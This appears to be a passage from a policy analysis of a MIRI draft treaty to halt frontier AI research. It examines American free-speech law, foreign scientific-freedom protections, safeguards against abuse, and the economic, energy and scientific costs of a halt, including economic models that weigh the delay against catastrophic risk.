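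The draft agreement sets no prison terms. Scher and colleagues suggest that countries might explore treating the deliberate development of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. They also note that the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 punished unauthorised disclosures with fines and imprisonment. Under current US law, someone who shares nuclear weapons secrets intending to harm the country can receive a life sentence.

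Prosecutors rarely use that law. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) explains that prosecutors usually charge people under the Espionage Act instead, and sometimes avoid a trial because it could reveal more secrets. An AI case would have the same difficulty, because proving that a researcher had found a dangerous training method might require prosecutors to explain how it worked. The threat of prison could still deter most people even if the government prosecuted very few.

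### How American law treats orders not to publish

American courts presume that prior restraints, government orders that forbid speech before it happens, are unconstitutional. In 1971, the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, although the government claimed this would damage national security. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he couldn't say that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Courts and lawyers have often used those words since as the test for prior restraints.

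The nearest precedent for an AI research ban is the "born secret" rule in the Atomic Energy Act. Under this rule, information about making atomic weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, whereas most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them. The rule applies even if the person works privately and has never seen a classified document. The government can release the information later.

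The born secret rule has faced one serious test. In March 1979, a federal judge ordered The Progressive, a magazine, not to publish Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb. He thought that wrongly restricting speech would do less harm than wrongly allowing publication, which could contribute to nuclear war. The Atomic Energy Act authorised the order, whereas no law had authorised the government to block the Pentagon Papers, which were also largely historical. About six months later, a newspaper printed similar information and the government dropped the case. No higher court ruled on it, so it is still unclear whether the rule is constitutional.

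Mark and Scher conclude that a system for classifying AI research would lead to prior restraints of this strict kind. They think the government might lose in court because it has no evidence about superintelligence comparable to the direct evidence it had of what a hydrogen bomb could do. This is a notable concession from Scher, who works at MIRI and favours restrictions. In *MIRI's Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, his team describes the analysis as a starting point and says it is outside their expertise.

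A born secret rule would also be harder to obey in AI than in nuclear physics. A physicist generally knows when a calculation is about a bomb, but an AI researcher may not know whether a method would "dramatically" reduce the compute needed until somebody has tested it. Courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to tell what it forbids.

### Whether code and model weights are speech

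The encryption disputes of the 1990s produced two important rulings on software. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and the government said he needed an export licence. In 1999, an appeal court ruled two to one that his source code, the version people can read, was expression and that the licence requirement was an unlawful prior restraint. The court then withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before they did, so *Bernstein* isn't a binding precedent.

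Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. In 2000, an appeals court ruled in his case, *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects source code, but that judges should also consider what the code can do. A year later, another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law was aimed at the program's function and not its ideas.

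Under these rulings, a paper that explains a method would be hardest for the government to restrict, and source code would be somewhat easier. A compute limit would raise fewer free speech problems, because a large training run is mainly an activity rather than speech. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the First Amendment protects scientific experiments.

Commentators disagree about whether the First Amendment protects model weights. Mark and Scher think courts would probably protect training algorithms, which engineers read and discuss, but not weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody reads. Trevino and Nikolich (2026) agree in *Securing the Weights* and describe releasing weights as conduct. But the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla warned in a comment to the US government, described by the legal publication Lawfare, that courts might find that export controls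 on publishing weights implicate the First Amendment and hinder scientific discussion.

AI output may have some protection too. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that the public has a right to receive information whether or not a person wrote it. *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (Lyons, 2026) reports that the first court to face the question said it was "not prepared" to call a language model's output speech, and that the case later settled. If TechFreedom is right, a law that stopped an AI system from answering questions about training methods would burden the asker's right to receive information. Restrictions on automated research might therefore raise free speech problems even when no human researcher is doing the work.

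### Whether a law carrying out a treaty could survive

A treaty can't override the First Amendment. The leading case is *Reid v. Covert* (1957). The military had tried Clarice Covert, a civilian, without a jury for killing her husband, an American sergeant, at an air base in England. An agreement with Britain allowed such trials, but the Supreme Court ruled that this one was unconstitutional. Four of the justices wrote that no agreement with another country could free Congress from the Constitution's limits. In 1988, the Court applied the same principle to speech when it struck down a ban on critical signs near foreign embassies. The government had argued that international law required it to protect diplomats' dignity.

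Congress would have to pass a law in any case. Mark and Scher find that no federal agency has the authority to classify AI research. They doubt that a president could rely on the Defense Production Act, which is meant to secure supplies for national defence.

Supporters could make a reasonable case for a narrow law. Congress would have explicitly authorised it, which it had not done for the attempt to block the Pentagon Papers. If the United States and China had both agreed to give up a valuable technology, that would be strong evidence that they considered the danger real. Courts also tend to defer to the government on national security. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid people from teaching designated terrorist groups how to resolve conflicts peacefully, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack the United States.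 In *The Progressive*, the judge blocked the article even though readers would still have needed plutonium and a great deal of engineering to build a bomb.

Opponents could reply that *Holder* covered only speech coordinated with terrorist groups. The Court said people remained free to speak independently, which a publication ban would prevent. The harm from a paper on training methods would also be indirect, because someone would still have to obtain chips, train a model and lose control of it. A court might ask why the government couldn't restrict chips instead. With thousands of papers already public, the government would also have to show that suppressing the next one would make a real difference.

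The opponents have the better argument against Article VIII as written, because its ban on publishing and teaching is broad and its key terms are vague. A law that covered only specified methods with large, measured gains would have a better chance of being upheld, especially if the government had to justify each order in court. But officials can't specify a method they don't know about, so this law would do little about unexpected discoveries, which are one of MIRI's main reasons for restricting research. Congress could instead punish people after they publish, which would avoid a prior restraint. Courts would still examine the law strictly, though, and punishment couldn't make the method secret again.

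If a court struck down the ban on publishing, the United States would still have promised other countries to enforce it. The government could avoid this conflict by refusing to accept that part of the treaty, as it did in 1992 when it ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights but rejected a clause requiring a ban on war propaganda. If it did the same here, American researchers could publish methods that China had to suppress, and China might not accept that.

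### Scientific freedom in other countries

Under Article 13 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, scientific research "shall be free of constraint". Governments can limit this freedom by law if the limits are necessary and proportionate and leave its essence intact. In 2020, the EU's highest court relied partly on Article 13 when it ruled against a Hungarian law that had driven the Central European University out of Budapest. So European judges will enforce academic freedom against a government, at least in matters that EU law covers.

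The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects scientific research but prohibits the reproductive cloning of human beings. Germany's constitution also guarantees freedom of science, yet German law has made it a crime since 1991 to create human embryos for research. These examples suggest that European courts could accept a narrow ban on a dangerous kind of AI research. They would be more likely to accept a ban that covered experiments and large training runs but left scientists free to discuss ideas.

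The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights has a wider reach. Article 15 commits governments to respecting "the freedom indispensable for scientific research", which they may limit only by law and only to promote the general welfare in a democratic society. China has ratified this covenant, while the United States has signed but not ratified it. The reverse is true of the covenant on civil and political rights, which protects freedom of expression. Neither country could therefore easily use these treaties to hold the other to a common standard.

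China's constitution also provides for freedom of scientific research, but Chinese courts can't strike down laws that violate it. After He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies in 2018, a Shenzhen court tried him in private and sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. No criminal law specifically prohibited the experiment at the time, though China later passed one. Scientists around the world had condemned his work, so the prosecution wasn't simply political repression. But the government could imprison someone in the same way for AI research that was harmless but politically inconvenient.

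An international agreement could make such abuse easier to excuse. Officials could accuse a critic of restricted research and say they were only meeting their obligations. They could also refuse to explain the evidence, claiming it was dangerous. Under Article VIII of MIRI's draft, researchers can ask the international Research Controls division which research is restricted. But if their own government punishes them wrongly, only another government can raise a dispute under Article XI. Foreign auditors would be looking for secret AI projects and might have little interest in defending someone accused of running one.

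### Which safeguards would help

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* warns that people could misuse its methods for political repression, excessive surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research. Governments could reduce these risks in several ways:

| Safeguard | Abuse it could prevent | Abuse it would not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow definition of restricted research | Officials gradually extending the ban to ordinary software or medicine | False accusations |
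| Warrants from an independent judge | Searches based on rumour or politics | Searches approved by judges who answer to the government |
| Automated screening | Inspectors reading private files out of curiosity | Officials secretly changing what the software looks for |
| Expiry dates | Emergency powers continuing because nobody reviews them | Routine renewal |

A narrow definition is useful only if it stays narrow, and the draft lets officials change it quickly. An American agency would normally have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments. Mark and Scher calculate that White House reviews can take up to 90 days before the comment period and another 90 after it. With the minimum 30 days for comments, the process could take seven months, not counting the time to write the rule. They want Congress to exempt AI regulators from much of this procedure because the technology changes so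 fast. But scientists could use public comments to warn that a rule would stop harmless work. As a compromise, urgent rules could take effect immediately, with public review required within a few months.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests having search warrants approved by an international judge, appointed with the consent of the country where the search takes place. This could stop one government from using inspections to harass another's scientists. In the United States, an American judge would probably have to approve the search as well, because of *Reid v. Covert*. Independent judges sometimes refuse requests. In February 2025, the court that oversees American foreign intelligence surveillance rejected a request connected with drug trafficking, then approved a new version in April, according to Intelligence Community News' *ODNI releases 13th annual IC transparency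 report*. Judges would find AI cases more difficult because they would depend on experts to tell them whether code was dangerous.

Automated screening is hard to scale because even a low error rate produces many false alarms. If software checked ten documents a day for each of 70,000 researchers and wrongly flagged one document in 1,000, it would produce 700 false alarms a day, and a person would have to read each one. Screening only the staff of leading companies would reduce the number to 50.

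Expiry dates have a discouraging record of ending government powers. Secrecy orders on inventions expire after one year unless the government renews them, yet it lifted only 40 in 2024, when more than 6,000 were already in force. Congress also put an expiry date on Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a major surveillance power, and then renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. Expiry dates would be stronger if renewal required officials to prove, in public where possible, that they still needed the power.

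Outsiders can judge whether these safeguards work only if governments publish what they do. The figures on secrecy orders are available because the Federation of American Scientists requested them under the Freedom of Information Act. The last public list of technologies that can lead to a secrecy order dates from 1971. A treaty could require every country to publish its yearly number of searches, blocked papers and prosecutions, with the reasons in general terms. This would expose some abuses in countries with a free press, but elsewhere a government could publish false numbers, and few people inside the country could safely contradict it.

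## What science and the economy would lose

Even if the courts upheld a research ban and officials never abused it, people would miss out on some of the benefits of better AI. Scher and colleagues accept that their draft agreement would mean forgoing useful capabilities and would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but they don't estimate either. Estimates of what AI is worth often combine several benefits, and a halt would affect each differently. In the table, efficiency research means work on training or running AI with less computing power.

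| What people would lose | Effect of a limit on training | Effect of a ban on efficiency research |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper use of present models | Some loss, because companies cut prices partly by training smaller models | Most of the loss |
| More capable models | Most of the loss | Further loss, because models trained within the limit would stop improving |
| Applications in particular sciences | Little loss so far, since most scientific models are small | Delayed loss, because scientists borrow methods from general AI research |
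| The open practice of computer science | Little direct loss | Loss of publication, shared code and teaching in restricted subjects |

### Cheaper use of present models

The best evidence on prices comes from *The Price of Progress*, which estimated that better algorithms cut the price of a given level of performance by about a factor of three each year. It used prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and counted the word-pieces each model needed to complete a test. To isolate the effect of algorithms, it looked at open-weight models. Any company can host these, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of the hardware.

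On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, the price of a given score fell 4.6-fold a year among the best-value open models. Hardware costs fell about 30% a year, so better algorithms account for a fall of about 3.2-fold a year (4.6 × 0.7, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.5 to 6.8). The result on a mathematics test was almost the same. But when the study included every open model, the algorithmic gain on GPQA Diamond disappeared. The threefold figure therefore applies mainly to customers who keep switching to the best-value model.

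Suppose a company pays $1 million a year for an AI service and never needs a better one. If algorithms become a times as efficient each year and hardware gets 30% cheaper, its bill after ten years is:

yearly bill = $1,000,000 × (0.7 / a)^10

| Gain from algorithms | Bill if hardware prices stay the same | Bill if hardware gets 30% cheaper each year |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000,000 | $28,000 |
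| 9% a year | $420,000 | $12,000 |
| 1.54-fold a year | $13,000 | $380 |
| 3-fold a year for three years, then none | $37,000 | $1,000 |
| 3-fold a year for ten years | $17 | $0.48 |

The 9% comes from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, which calculated how much training efficiency had improved, excluding gains that depend on scale. It notes that this is much lower than other measures. At the other extreme, a $1 million service is unlikely to end up costing 48 cents, because past rates probably can't last for ten years.

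The company would lose less than readers might infer from the table. Over the ten years it would pay about $3.2 million if hardware alone got cheaper, and $1.3 million if algorithms also improved threefold a year. People who can't afford the service today would lose more. A clinic willing to pay $1,000 a year could buy it within five years if both trends continued, but would wait about 19 years if hardware alone improved.

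MIRI's draft would also restrict research into better chips, so hardware might not get much cheaper either. The hardwired pause could avoid some of this loss, because its chips would run existing models very efficiently.

### Energy use

In 2025, the International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world total. It expected annual use to reach about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030. Its scenarios for 2035 ranged from about 700 to 1,700 terawatt-hours, mostly because nobody knows how much AI people will use.

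Efficiency research could reduce this total or increase it. If a new method needs a third of the energy for each answer, AI also becomes cheaper and people use more of it. When the price falls as much as the energy needed, total energy use changes by a factor of:

3^(e − 1)

Here e is the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly people respond to a lower price. Total energy use falls by 42% if e is 0.5 and rises by 73% if e is 1.5.

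*The Price of Progress* gives some reason to expect a strong response to falling prices. The price per token generally fell, but the cost of running the best available model on the paper's tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer. During a halt, people couldn't switch to larger models, so efficiency gains would be more likely to save energy than they are now.

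A halt on more capable AI could also avoid some damage to the climate. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) estimates that, without new climate policy, warming caused by AI would offset about a fifth of its economic gains if AI affects growth as earlier information technology did, and about a quarter if its effect is more like that of the Industrial Revolution. Most of the gains would remain in both cases, so this is a modest argument for a halt, and a government could reduce the damage through climate policy instead.

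### More capable models

Forecasts of how much AI will add to economic growth vary too widely to be much help in estimating what a halt would cost. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) found predictions for the next decade ranging from 0.1% to 30% of extra growth a year.

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, published by Anthropic, model three scenarios for 2030. In the mildest, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. In the most extreme, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and the American economy grows by 15% a year. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively but think the economy will respond slowly. They consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5% as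 a more reasonable baseline. Economists surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* gave a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030 a 14% chance.

There appears to be no published estimate of the losses from a freeze lasting decades. Guthmann (2026), in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, asked for help with a simpler question, how much benefit people lose for each year without frontier training, and had not seen a great analysis of it. *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026), a blog post, considers a shorter pause that makes AI progress five times slower. It assumes that some harmless research would also slow by 15%, because regulators could not perfectly distinguish it from the research they wanted to stop.

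A rough calculation shows why the growth forecast matters so much. Suppose the economy grows 2% a year without AI, and a 20-year freeze removes all of AI's extra growth:

| Extra growth AI would have brought | Basis | How much smaller the economy is after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points a year | Lowest forecast in AI Frontiers' range | 2% |
| 0.5 points a year | Roughly Korinek and colleagues' mildest scenario | 9% |
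| 2.5 points a year | Moll and Imas's baseline | 38% |
| 13 points a year | Korinek and colleagues' most extreme scenario | 91% |

These figures for the loss are too high because existing models would still contribute something. They also depend on AI causing no catastrophe. Neither paper claims that its growth rates would last for 20 years.

Politicians and investors often worry more about the immediate shock. David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI until March 2026, said that AI had produced 75% of American growth in the first quarter and that stopping its progress would amount to halting the economy, according to Fortune (2026). NDTV's *AI's Wobbly House Of Cards Puts Markets And US Economy At Risk* reports estimates of about half. Sacks's figure is a share of growth, so even if it is right, an economy growing at 2% would still grow at 0.5% without AI's contribution.

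A fall in share prices would add to the damage. According to NDTV, the companies in the S&P 500 have gained nearly $33 trillion in value since late 2022, and most of the gain went to companies that depend on AI. *AI briefing*, by Bivens for the Economic Policy Institute, uses a standard estimate that people spend about two cents less for every dollar they lose in shares. A $10 trillion fall would therefore reduce spending by $200 billion, or 0.65% of GDP. Losing the whole $33 trillion would reduce spending by about 2% of GDP. Together with a collapse in data centre construction, this could cause a recession. But it would be a one-off loss, whereas the cost of slower growth would keep increasing for as long as the freeze lasted.

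### Applications in particular sciences

AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind model, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. Scientists had often spent months or years working out a single shape in the laboratory. DeepMind trained the model on 128 processor cores for about 11 days, using roughly 3 × 10^21 FLOP. That training run wouldn't have needed approval under MIRI's draft. But AlphaFold 2 relies heavily on attention, a method that other researchers had developed for translating languages.

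GraphCast, DeepMind's weather model, can produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip. In its developers' tests, it beat the leading conventional system on about 90% of measures. Training took about four weeks on 32 of Google's chips, or around 10^22 FLOP if they ran at half their peak speed. That training run would have been close to the Monitored Threshold and far below the Strict Threshold.

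EvolutionaryScale trained the largest version of ESM3, a model for designing proteins, with 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP. This is just above the Strict Threshold, so the project would have needed an exemption.

In 2026, OpenAI announced that AI had solved a mathematical problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Moll and Imas cite the announcement as a sign that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening. A model able to do this almost certainly took far more than 10^24 FLOP to train, since OpenAI's much weaker gpt-oss-120B took about five times that amount. The draft's exemption for specific applications would be hard to apply to such a model, because the skills that help it prove theorems could also help it improve AI.

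The proposed compute limit would have allowed AlphaFold 2 and GraphCast, but it would probably have prevented the Navier–Stokes result. A ban on algorithmic research could also have prevented AlphaFold 2 if governments had imposed it before anyone invented the attention mechanism. The loss to science from a ban starting today would grow slowly, because biologists and meteorologists could keep applying known methods for years. Nobody knows how soon they would need new ones.

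### The open practice of computer science

Computer scientists usually publish their methods and share their code so that others can check the results and build on them. *The Price of Progress*, for example, combined public test results with archived prices, used models that anyone can run, and put its data and code online. Officials would need studies like this to decide how far to lower a compute limit. If researchers couldn't publish detailed work on efficiency, governments might know less about the problem they were trying to control.

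The best evidence on how restricted access affects research comes from genetics. Around 2001, the company Celera sequenced some human genes before the public Human Genome Project did, and limited how others could use the data for up to two years. The economist Heidi Williams later compared these genes with ones that had always been public and found that Celera's restrictions had reduced later research and product development by about 20 to 30%. Researchers could still pay for access to Celera's data, so a ban might have a larger effect on the subjects it covered.

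Universities would suffer much of this loss. Companies build nearly all of the most advanced models, but academics still write many of the most influential papers. FlashAttention, for example, came from a group at Stanford that included doctoral students. A research ban could end the main line of work of a group like that, while a compute limit would barely affect it.

Universities also benefit from efficiency research because it makes experiments cheaper. According to *The Price of Progress*, running a popular programming test on some models costs thousands of dollars, and one team spent $5,000 testing how well GPT-4 handled long documents. Independent safety researchers face the same prices. If those prices stopped falling, more of the testing would be left to AI companies.

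There seem to be no estimates of the effect on students. They could still study existing methods, but they couldn't write a thesis on improving them, and many talented people would probably choose another field. This would eventually be a problem for the agreement too, since inspectors must be able to recognise new training methods.

### Weighing delay against catastrophe

Several researchers have tried to calculate how much risk would be worth taking for AI's benefits. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, compares faster economic growth with the danger of human extinction. In the simplest model of the 2023 working-paper version, society should keep using advanced AI until:

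value of a year of life / yearly consumption = growth rate / yearly risk of extinction

An American values a year of life at about $250,000 and consumes about $40,000 a year, a ratio of about 6. The ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose. People should continue with AI only while the growth rate it brings, divided by the yearly risk of extinction, is higher than this ratio. If AI brings 10% growth with a 1% yearly risk, the result is 10, so they should carry on for a while. If the risk is 2%, the result is 5 and they should stop immediately.

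In the model, how long AI growth should continue depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to people who already have plenty. Economists measure this with a number called γ. When γ is 1, the best choice is 40 years of AI growth, which makes consumption 55 times as high but carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, the best choice is only four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction.

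Jones then considers a single gamble, in which AI either kills everyone at once or raises growth from 2% to 10% for good. These are the highest risks worth taking:

| γ | If AI only raises growth | If AI also doubles life expectancy to 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 5% | 29% |
| 3 | 2% | 27% |

Even if AI made everyone infinitely rich, the 5% in the middle row would rise only to 7%. So unless γ is close to 1, the main loss from a halt in this model is longer lives. A person who expects AI to bring wealth but few medical advances should accept very little risk.

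Jones describes the yearly risks as "completely made up" and leaves out the possibility that waiting would make AI safer. Houlden (2024) extended the model in a forum post to include safety research during a pause. A programming error affected the original results. In the corrected code, released in August 2025, pausing is the best choice in some cases.

Bostrom models the benefits of waiting in more detail. The best delay depends on the initial risk, on how fast safety research reduces it, and on whether people care less about years of life in the distant future. A 3% discount rate means that each year counts 3% less than the one before it:

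| Initial risk of catastrophe | Yearly reduction in risk | Best delay without discounting | Best delay with a 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | None | None |
| 50% | 1% | None | 29 years |
| 80% | 1% | 14 years | 76 years |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11 years |
| 80% | 10% | 14 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |

Discounting favours delay because most of the benefit in the model is extra years of life centuries from now. The delays are longest when the risk is high and safety progress is slow, the assumptions closest to MIRI's view. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives instead of more than a thousand, the highest risk worth taking immediately would fall from 97% to 33%.

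Bostrom stresses that a complete judgement would have to consider other factors, such as future generations. These factors could change the answer in either direction. In Jones's model, giving future generations more weight lowers the acceptable risk if AI doesn't extend lives, because extinction would be a greater loss. If AI does extend lives, giving them more weight can raise the acceptable risk above 90%, because they would live longer too.

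Medical progress during a halt would lower people's risk of dying while they wait for superintelligence. Bostrom imagines a case in which scientists expect to slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, without superintelligence. People could then wait 50 years with a lower risk of death than they face over ten years today. Even someone who thinks a long halt is necessary therefore has a strong reason to protect medical AI from a research ban.

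*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out that the sudden progress critics fear after a halt would also make up some of the lost time, because developers with more chips would reach later milestones faster. A halt that also stopped chip production would not have this advantage.

### What people could still gain from existing models

MIRI's draft would allow continued use of today's models, which people in much of the economy are still learning to use. By July 2026, no study had found a significant effect of AI on the labour market as a whole, and economists had no established method for measuring its potential productivity gains, according to The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare*.

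Studies of particular jobs have found productivity gains from AI. In one of the largest, more than 5,000 customer service workers resolved about 15% more problems an hour with an AI assistant, and the least experienced improved the most. The assistant used a version of GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, so developers could still train a model with that much compute under the draft. Danish researchers found much smaller benefits across 11 occupations. Workers who used chatbots saved about 3% of their time, with no clear effect on their pay or hours.

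New technologies often take decades to raise productivity. American factories began installing electric motors in the 1880s but gained most of the benefit in the 1920s, after they had redesigned their buildings around the motors. If AI follows a similar path, businesses would still have years of improvements to make with existing models during a halt. But AI's weak effect on productivity so far could also mean that present models aren't reliable enough for most work. A halt would then prevent the better models businesses are waiting for.

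The gains from existing models could make up for a freeze only if the freeze prevented little growth. If the 15% improvement in customer service spread to a fifth of all work, total output would rise by about 3%, or a year and a half of normal growth. That would more than cover the loss in the lowest forecast above, but only about a third of the loss if AI would otherwise have added half a percentage point to growth each year.

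A ban on efficiency research would make even these gains harder to get, because businesses are less likely to adopt a service that stays expensive. Governments could reduce this loss by restricting only training methods and letting researchers make existing models cheaper to run, but cheaper models would also help anyone using a small unmonitored cluster.
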